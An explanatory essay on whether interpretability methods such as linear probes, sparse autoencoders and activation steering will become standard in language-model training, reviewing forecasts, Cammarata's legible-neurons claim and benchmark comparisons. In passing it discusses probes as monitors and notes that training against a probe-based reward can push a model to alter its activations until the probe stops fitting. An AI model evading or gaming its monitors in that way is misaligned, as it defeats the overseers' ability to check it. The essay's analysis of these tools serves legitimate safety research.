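# Will interpretability and probing become standard tools for training language models?

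## Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, and what absorption means

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design a large language model's training, but they do not write the resulting computation by hand. In almost all cases they do not understand it either, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They can build a capable model without understanding it.

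Much of the work on model internals aimed to improve safety. A developer who can inspect a model's computation might catch dangerous behaviour that its text does not reveal. The same tools could in principle help build better models, and some researchers forecast that developers will adopt them routinely. On this "readiness view", developers have so far left most of the tools out of training because the tools are immature, and will adopt them once they are cheap and reliable. Testing that forecast requires defining the methods and what counts as adopting them.

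### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the result, and each block adds its output to the list. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

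An activation, usually written h, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model, h has thousands of entries, and a text of 1,000 tokens passing through 40 layers produces 40,000 of these lists. Activations depend on the input, unlike weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input.

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The methods below assume that some directions in that space, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces this idea to Word2vec, a system that predates current language models and represents words as lists of numbers. In Word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

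### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from activations, such as whether a claim is false. To build one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs the model on each, stores the activation at a chosen layer and fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The constant b shifts the result; *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) sets it to zero without apparent harm. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts any score s into a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimated probability that the property is present. Fitting adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

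Linear probes take little compute to train and run. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early account of the method, points out that the fitting problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Running a trained probe takes one multiplication per entry of h, which is negligible compared with running the model.

A linear probe measures only whether a flat boundary separates the two classes of activation at that layer. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes find correlations, and that a high score does not show that the model uses the information to produce its answer. The training examples also matter. If the false statements happen to be longer than the true ones, the probe may learn to detect length instead of truth. To turn p into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false positive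 rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags, but lets more harmful cases through.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property for which someone supplied labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. If so, single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and examining them one at a time reveals little about what the model represents.

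An SAE has two parts and a loss:

- encoder: f = ReLU(E·h + c)
- decoder: ĥ = D·f + d
- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder turns h into the sparse code f, which has many more entries than h, nearly all of them zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the code, and the columns of D are the dictionary entries, each a direction in activation space. Training adjusts E, D, c and d. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the entries of f, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first.

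A small example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Suppose h = (1, 0.5, −1), d = 0, and the dictionary contains the entries (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). Using both entries, at strengths 1 and 0.5, reconstructs h exactly and gives a sparsity sum of 1.5. Using only the first, at strength 1, leaves a squared error of 0.25 and gives a sparsity sum of 1. With λ = 1, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so using one entry gives the lower loss. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.15 and 0.35, so using both does.

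*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a loss of this form on small models such as Pythia-70M. Later variants enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest entries or zeroing every entry below a threshold. As an example of current sizes, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. About 80 or 160 entries were active at a time, and 80 is about half a per cent of the smaller dictionary. They also replaced the running model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of its performance survived. Codes with more active entries generally preserved more performance, although the number of active entries made little difference to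 how closely the reconstructions matched the original activations.

In an SAE, "feature" means one dictionary entry. An entry may not match a concept a person would recognise, so *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs, calls the entries "latents" instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a low training loss does not imply interpretability, and that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. He and colleagues found their larger dictionary less stable than the smaller one on the outputs of attention blocks, and suggest that it may split one stable feature into several finer, less consistent ones.

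### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, by adding or removing a direction in its activations. At a chosen layer the operator replaces h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength and the sign of the push. The remaining layers process h' in place of h. The weights stay as they were, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

Researchers obtain v in several ways. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took a pair of prompts with opposite meanings, such as love and hate, and subtracted one activation from the other. It is now common to average over many examples. In the method Lambert describes for "persona vectors", which represent personality traits, a language model writes instructions that elicit or suppress a trait, the target model answers under both, and v is the difference between the two mean activations.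 An SAE also supplies directions. He and colleagues passed one example of a refusal through their SAE, selected entries that were active most often and most strongly on its tokens, and used them to push the model towards refusing requests.

The effect of steering depends on the size of α. In Lambert's illustration, a model steered with a vector for "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5 and produces extreme content at 2.5, while a negative α suppresses the trait. The effect also depends on the activation the vector is added to and on the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. One variant intervenes only when an activation's component along a chosen direction falls below a threshold, and then adds just enough of the direction to bring the component back to the threshold.

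### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three numbers per activation, and a researcher has fitted a probe for false claims with w = (2, −1, 1) and b = 0.5. The model processes a claim and produces h = (1, 0.5, −1). The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the probe classifies the claim as probably false.

Suppose the mean activation is (1, 0.5, −0.5) over false claims and (0, 0.5, −1.5) over true ones. The steering vector is the difference, v = (1, 0, 1). To push the activation away from falsehood, the researcher sets α = −1, which gives h' = (0, 0.5, −2). The new score is 0 − 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −2, and sigmoid(−2) is about 0.12.

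In general, steering changes the probe's score by α(w·v), which here is −1 × 3. A steering vector at right angles to w therefore leaves the probe's output unchanged. With v = (1, 2, 0), for example, w·v is zero and p stays at 0.73, although every later layer receives a different activation. The vectors w and v need not point the same way, because w comes from optimising a classification and v from subtracting two averages, a contrast that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) draws.

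The fall from 0.73 to 0.12 also does not show that the model would now write something truer. Testing that requires examining the text it generates, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) sets up such a test. The experimenters compute v by contrasting one class of responses with the rest, add αv at layer 40 for every token, and classify the new outputs with the same judging pipeline as before. The model always picks its most probable next token, so its outputs do not vary by chance, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control.

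### Where activations could enter training

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token of a large body of text. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, and Lambert divides it by method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, the developer typically trains a reward model to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes highly scored answers more likely. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems. All these stages use data and a loss or reward, and developers could use a signal from the model's activations in any of these.

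Before training starts, a developer can measure how far a training example shifts a model's activations along a direction linked to an unwanted trait, and drop the example if the shift is large. Lambert reports that screening with persona vectors catches examples that filters based on language models miss.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a quantity called the loss. A developer could add a probe's output to the loss as a penalty, or change the activations while the loss is computed. Lambert describes a method of the second kind, preventative training, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. The vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the data, so the weights have to change less in that direction.

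A reward scores the model's whole answers. Using the probe from the worked example, a developer could subtract half of p, the probe's estimate of the probability of falsehood, from the reward. A correct answer worth 1 point would then earn about 0.63 if p were 0.73. The optimiser can raise that reward by making answers more truthful, or by changing the activations until the probe no longer fits them.

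### Four uses, and the meaning of absorption

Developers can use these methods to monitor deployed traffic, debug faults, steer a model at run time, and train it through data, loss or reward. Sharkey and colleagues list a wider set of goals for the field, including predicting behaviour in new situations, but these four are the ones that affect how a company builds and runs a model. Monitoring changes neither the model's weights nor its activations. Debugging changes nothing directly, though its findings may lead a developer to alter the training data. Steering changes activations during a run but not the weights, while training changes the weights themselves.

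A method is absorbed when it becomes a default part of how developers build models because it makes the models better or cheaper to build. The definition includes the reason for adoption because a company may also adopt a method to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers, and can drop it when that pressure ends. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often performance, and argue that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of implementation as part of the tax. When a method is absorbed, its benefits to developers outweigh these drawbacks.

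Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference fine-tuning, is a safety-motivated method that developers have absorbed. Dung and Mai call it a default ingredient in many pipelines, and point to its moderate cost and the more usable models it produces. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says all the leading labs use it, and Lambert writes that a good model has required preference tuning since late 2023.

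Using a probe to monitor a model is weaker evidence of absorption than using it in training, because a company can add a probe to a finished model or remove it without changing the model. Monitoring may reduce misuse or legal exposure without making the next model more capable or cheaper. A monitor has to separate harmful from harmless traffic for a model whose weights are fixed, whereas a probe used in a reward has to stay accurate while training changes the activations it reads.

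Still, a monitor that runs on live traffic is some evidence of maturity. It shows that a developer has built access to activations into its serving software and considers the false positive rate tolerable at scale. On the readiness view, a lack of maturity is what keeps these tools from becoming standard in training.

### A ladder of adoption

"Labs use interpretability" can mean anything from a single experiment to a standing part of every training run. Five rungs keep the cases apart.

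| Rung | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Published | Researchers have reported that the method works on some model, often a small or open one. |
| 2. Tried on a production model | Someone has run the method on a model that a developer offers to users, as an experiment. |
| 3. Documented once for a released model | The developer states, for example in a system card (the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release), that the method played a part in building, testing or guarding one particular model. |
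| 4. Routine at one developer | The developer reports the method for successive models or describes it as a standing part of its process. |
| 5. Default across developers | Most leading developers use the method as a matter of course. |

A method's place on the ladder depends on its use, so the same probe could be on the fourth rung for monitoring and the first for training. A method is absorbed if it reaches the fifth rung for a use in building models and developers took it there to make models better or cheaper. The steering experiments by He and colleagues reach the second rung because they used Qwen3 models that had already been trained.

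Lambert remarks that large companies often keep cutting-edge post-training research to themselves, so public documents may understate how much they use a method. A method mentioned once in a system card may be routine at that company. But a single mention, even a prominent one, may also describe a trial that the developer never repeated.

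## The forecasts and the argument behind them

Most people who forecast wide use of interpretability work for companies that sell interpretability tools or the models those tools examine. Some predict that researchers will understand what happens inside models, while others predict that developers will use the tools to build models. Researchers could understand models without developers changing how they train them, so the first prediction only partly supports the readiness view.

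### The forecasts in date order

In August 2024 Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that builds interpretability tools, announced $7 million in seed funding. It promised developers a product for debugging and editing models, and claimed that its approach could reduce the need for expensive retraining and for trial and error with prompts. Nnamdi Iregbulem, a partner at Lightspeed, the venture firm that led the round, predicted that the tools would become a "fundamental primitive in AI development", but gave no date. Both Goodfire and Lightspeed stood to gain financially if developers adopted the tools.

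The commercial argument is that a tool that finds and removes a model's faults could pay for itself. Companies often work around an unreliable model by writing long prompts, retrying failed requests and paying for a second model to check the first, and these workarounds cost money for as long as the model runs. The announcement gives no figures for how much such a tool would save. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. That is evidence of demand for more reliable models, but prompting and fine-tuning also serve that demand.

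In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set the company a target that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a longer-term prediction, writing that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He did not list the problems for either date or give a threshold for "most", so observers could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the target.

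Both dates concern diagnosis. Amodei compares the future tool to an MRI scanner. A developer would scan a model, treat the fault with ordinary training methods and scan again. He advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability outputs, because those outputs would no longer be an independent check. His forecast could therefore come true in full even if no developer used signals from a model's internals in its losses or rewards.

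Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations for decisions, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest more themselves. He adds that legal duties to explain decisions keep current models out of mortgage assessment. Anthropic would benefit if interpretability opened such markets, but adopting a tool to meet a legal duty would not count as absorption.

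In February 2026, Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, made the most direct forecast about training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he predicts that developers will use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example, a process he calls intentional design. He gives the example of a text in which a model solves simple mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but teaches it to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants developers to be able to train the model on these texts so that it improves at mathematics without picking up the pirate speech.

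To see what a text would teach, he splits the training signal into SAE features. Training computes a gradient g, which points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the model the other way. For each dictionary entry i, with direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ at a given token, the calculation is

score of entry i = average over tokens of fᵢ(dᵢ·g)

Suppose the entry for pirate speech has direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 2 at some token, and the gradient there is (0.3, −0.5, 0). The token contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1 to the entry's score. Since the gradient points towards higher loss, a negative score means that training would tend to strengthen the entry. A developer could then read the labels of the most affected entries, find "pirate speech" among them and block that part of the update.

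Blocking the pirate style is harder than finding it. McGrath reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the style. He says that other algorithms avoid this problem and lists several that his team has drawn on. He expects the vast majority of the initial benefit to come in post-training, because pretraining has by then formed most of the model's internal structure, which gives the tools more to work with. He sets no deadline and describes the techniques as early. Goodfire's business depends on developers wanting these techniques.

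In April 2026 the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models released Qwen-Scope, a toolkit of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Alibaba Cloud presented it as a way to improve models as well as interpret them, and claimed that interpretability can be one of the core engines of model evolution. The examples cover data selection, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the choice of benchmarks. The claim is about what the tools can do, again without a date, and the announcement names no released model that Alibaba trained with their help. Alibaba also sells cloud services, and a free toolkit may draw developers to both those and its models. Still, this is the only one of these forecasts of use that comes from a company that trains large language models.

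None of these forecasters says when developers will routinely use internal signals in training. Only Amodei gives dates, and they are for diagnosis. The forecasters are also not fully independent. Amodei thanks McGrath for comments on his draft, and McGrath's essay uses Amodei's metaphor of AI progress as a bus that people can steer but not stop.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the forecasts rest on an argument with four premises:

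1. The methods work in principle. They can detect properties, locate faults and change behaviour.
2. Developers do not use them widely because the methods cost too much, demand rare expertise, do not scale to the largest models or are unreliable.
3. These obstacles are shrinking.
4. Developers adopt methods that pay.

The conclusion is that developers will make the methods a standard part of building models.

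Amodei supplies most of the evidence that the methods work in principle. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads to the answer, Austin. In another exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can help an investigation, though Amodei does not report how well the teams would have done without them.

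McGrath gives the fullest account of the obstacles. SAEs are designed to find straight directions, but many of a model's representations have a curved structure that researchers cannot yet exploit without substantial effort. Few tools exist for interpreting gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model produces long outputs with a random choice at each token, which leaves a huge amount to interpret. A component's meaning can also change during training, so a label that was accurate at the start may be wrong later. And any tool that runs during training has to be useful enough to justify its computing time. These obstacles are serious, but they may not be why developers leave the tools out, since a developer might have no use for the tools even without them.

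Amodei cites the pace of research as evidence that the obstacles are shrinking. A year before he wrote, nobody could trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it. But by his own figures, much remained to be found. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them. Anthropic's researchers had found only a small number of circuits, the chains of features that carry out a computation, all by hand. Amodei also worries that AI as powerful as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools mature.

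The premise that developers adopt what they find useful is plausible, and RLHF is a good precedent for it. The closest thing to evidence that interpretability would be useful comes from Alibaba, which reported better data selection and fewer outputs that mix languages or repeat themselves endlessly. However, Alibaba was assessing its own tool on its own models. Goodfire's 2024 claim about retraining and prompts was only a promise.

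Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires mature tools to offer a larger net gain than the alternatives. Suppose prompting costs 1 unit and yields an improvement worth 9, for a net gain of 8. An interpretability tool that yields an improvement worth 8 would only match prompting if it were free, so no fall in its cost would give a developer a reason to switch. A tool that yields an improvement worth 12 would become the better choice once it cost less than 4. The readiness view assumes that most interpretability tools resemble the second one, but none of the forecasters compares a tool with a well-tuned baseline to show this. Baselines also improve over time, so the tools have to improve faster to catch up.

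### Cammarata's case for legible neurons

The newest reason for optimism is that models may be easier to read than previously thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay published on 15 October 2026, argues that researchers can study a model's own neurons directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, wrote the essay and calls it a working hypothesis. A neuron here is a single unit inside a feed-forward block that outputs one number for each token.

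SAEs were meant to solve the problem of neurons that mix unrelated concepts. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends step by step to related things. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he judged 99–100% of those in the new version easy to interpret.

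For language models, his essay and a report in the Hindustan Times give figures that commentators soon set side by side:

| Model and year of analysis | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | About 1.7% interpretable, by the project's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have just one main meaning |
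| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | Roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The lowest and highest figures in the table, 1.7% and 90%, come from different models and count different things, so they don't show a rise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also says in a review of the essay that they shouldn't be read as one. The Qwen3-32B audit counts poles, and a pole is one sign of a neuron's output. If a neuron's positive values had one meaning and its negative values another, the audit could count two poles with one job each.

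The two GPT-2 XL figures at least come from the same model. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. But the tools and the test both changed between the two analyses. The 2023 project scored explanations that a language model had written for each neuron, whereas the new figure counts neurons with one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning to a careful reader and still score poorly on an automatic test. Cammarata himself notes that the share depends on how many weak responses are included and what counts as "one thing", and he asks readers to treat the number as a rough guide.

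Reactions to the essay split roughly by profession. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw rapturous reactions from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers called it fine. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still seem to him to mix meanings.

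Nanda's other reservation would apply even if the definition were precise. The Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different, even dangerous, when it fires together with another neuron, and a catalogue of single neurons would not reveal that. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. His figure need not conflict with the 90%, because someone can know what most of the parts respond to and still understand very little of what they compute together.

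Some of the technical work on neurons supports Cammarata. Nine months before his essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test, since most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues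 acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, with several unrelated roles.

Outside Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They did this work for an Anthropic fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be used for unrelated subjects on separate occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

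The evidence on scale fits the readiness view less well. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept grew about twentyfold because the largest model has far more neurons. Explaining how a model processes a single token therefore means reading more neurons as models grow. Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects size to help because larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and each neuron explained leaves fewer possibilities for the rest. AI agents could also do much of the reading. Neither side has yet shown how the total effort changes in the largest commercial models.

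### Why legible neurons would not be enough

If Cammarata is right, a developer would not have to train a new SAE for every model and could use a catalogue of neurons that agents had compiled. That would reduce some obstacles, which supports the premises about cost and expertise, but it does not show whether the tools are more worthwhile than the alternatives.

Dean Ball writes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that with far more advanced interpretability, developers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, turn up the good ones and monitor the model as it runs. He cautions that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from them. Ball works at OpenAI, so he too has a professional stake in AI's prospects.

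A catalogue of neurons would leave most of the work of improving a model still to do. A developer who had a correct label for every neuron and wanted fewer false claims in the model's answers would still have to work out which neurons, in which combinations, produce those claims. Cammarata expects the building blocks of deception to have a fine structure that researchers will discover only by looking, so a single neuron labelled "deception" is unlikely to be enough to identify them. The developer would then have to find a change to the data, the loss or the weights that reduces false claims without harming anything else. This can fail even with a label, as in McGrath's pirate example, where deleting a labelled direction from the gradient didn't work. Finally, the change would have to work better than whatever else the developer could have bought for the same money, such as more preference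 data or a better LLM judge.

Developers adopted RLHF although nobody could explain in detail what it changed inside a model. Developers can train directly for any behaviour they can measure. Neurons that people can interpret would help most where that measurement fails, for instance when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The case for adopting interpretability tools depends on how often such failures cause developers problems.

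### Rival explanations

Three other explanations fit the same lack of adoption. First, simpler methods may work as well. McGrath concedes in a footnote that a developer could fix his pirate example by preference training on pairs of pirate and ordinary solutions, and his colleagues Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discuss in a podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, why SAE features sometimes detect hallucinations or harmful intent less well than classifiers trained on raw activations. Second, the methods may give developers nothing useful to optimise. A neuron label is not a score that training can improve, and a probe's score may stop tracking the property it measures once the model is trained to improve that score. McGrath finds most proposed benchmarks for interpretability unconvincing, but argues that intentional design provides a direct measure, which is whether training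 produced the desired result. Third, developers may deliberately keep these tools out of training, as Amodei recommends, to preserve an independent check. McGrath hopes to address that concern by using different tools for training and testing. If simpler methods are the reason, developers will not adopt better interpretability tools until they face tasks on which those methods fail. If the signals do not survive optimisation, developers may use better tools to monitor and debug models but gain little from training on them. If developers are holding back to preserve a check, more reliable tools could strengthen their reasons for doing so.

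## Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs and steering lag behind simpler methods only because they are immature, they should catch up as researchers improve them. Since early 2025, several teams have run controlled comparisons, mostly on open models with two to nine billion parameters. In several of these, a plain probe performed best. Probes also read the model's activations, so a poor result for SAEs is not always evidence against methods that use model internals.

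### The setbacks of early 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, compared a dozen methods on each of two tasks. In the detection task, a method had to tell whether a passage contains a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, it had to make a model work the concept into its answers. The tests used the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, at two layers each.

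For each layer, the researchers sampled 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAE entries, so every concept had an entry that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that need labelled data, they built 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it, for less than a cent per concept. The detection test also included hard cases that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

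The measure for detection is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, an LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. These are the averages over the four layers for the main methods:

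| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
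| SAE entry chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier point that probe directions and steering directions can differ. SAEs did poorly on both tasks when the team chose entries by their labels. When the team used the labelled examples to choose entries instead, the detection score rose to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that only counts words, but steering did not improve.

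Some of the SAEs' weakness may come from their labels. An automatic pipeline wrote these, and Wu and colleagues say it favours single words over broader ideas. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction tuning. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 both intervene on activations and did far better than the SAEs, so prompting doesn't rank above the SAEs simply because it leaves activations alone. However, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn their interventions from examples of the desired output.

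A month later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested whether SAEs help people build classifiers. They collected 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. For each data set, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and probes on the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

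To score the methods, they imitated a practitioner who trains several classifiers, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new test data. They ran this procedure once with the ordinary classifiers alone and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also found no meaningful gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels in the training data, the harder conditions in which they had expected SAEs to help.

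SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

How well SAEs seemed to do also depended on the strength of the baseline. When all probes read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the data sets. SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could use every token and the ordinary probes could not. That fell to 8.7% against an ordinary probe that could also combine information from every token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal companion piece, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

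One exception came from a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE entry led the team to mislabelled sentences, and a plain probe then found such sentences too. But on the sentences that a panel of three language models judged mislabelled, the SAE entry was considerably more accurate than the plain probe. This is a small success in finding faults in training data, a task closer to a developer's work than most of the other tasks.

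Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its plans after similar results. In an earlier update, the team had named scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". The team had used SAEs and linear probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and had tested them on prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than the linear probes, which the team found to be very effective and to need little compute.

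The team had other reasons besides that experiment. A member of the team told Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, that several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including attempts to remove knowledge from a model. SAEs also missed some features, and entries often stayed inactive on text they should have responded to. The few successes seemed niche, contrived or limited to discovery.

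### Whether a perfect SAE would win

Marks objected that such experiments do not really test SAEs, because even if an SAE split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, probes restricted to a few of those features might not generalise much better than ordinary probes.

Simple algebra supports part of this objection. If an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, then h = D·f + d, and the score of any ordinary probe would equal

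w·h + b = (Dᵀw)·f + (w·d + b)

where Dᵀw lists the product of w with each dictionary entry. A probe on the SAE code f could therefore always match a linear probe on h, but perfect reconstruction alone gives it no reason to do better. Any lead would have to come from sparsity. A probe limited to a few meaningful entries has less opportunity to learn accidents of the training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for this advantage. They acknowledge that even the model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild one.

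The DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He would have been happy if they had done slightly worse than the probes. The large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because "harmful intent" is not a single concept inside the model.

This disagreement matters for the readiness view because even mature SAEs may never lead on tasks like this if Marks is right, but better SAEs could close most of the gap if the reply is right. But a developer who already has a low-compute probe would gain little from an SAE that only matches its performance.

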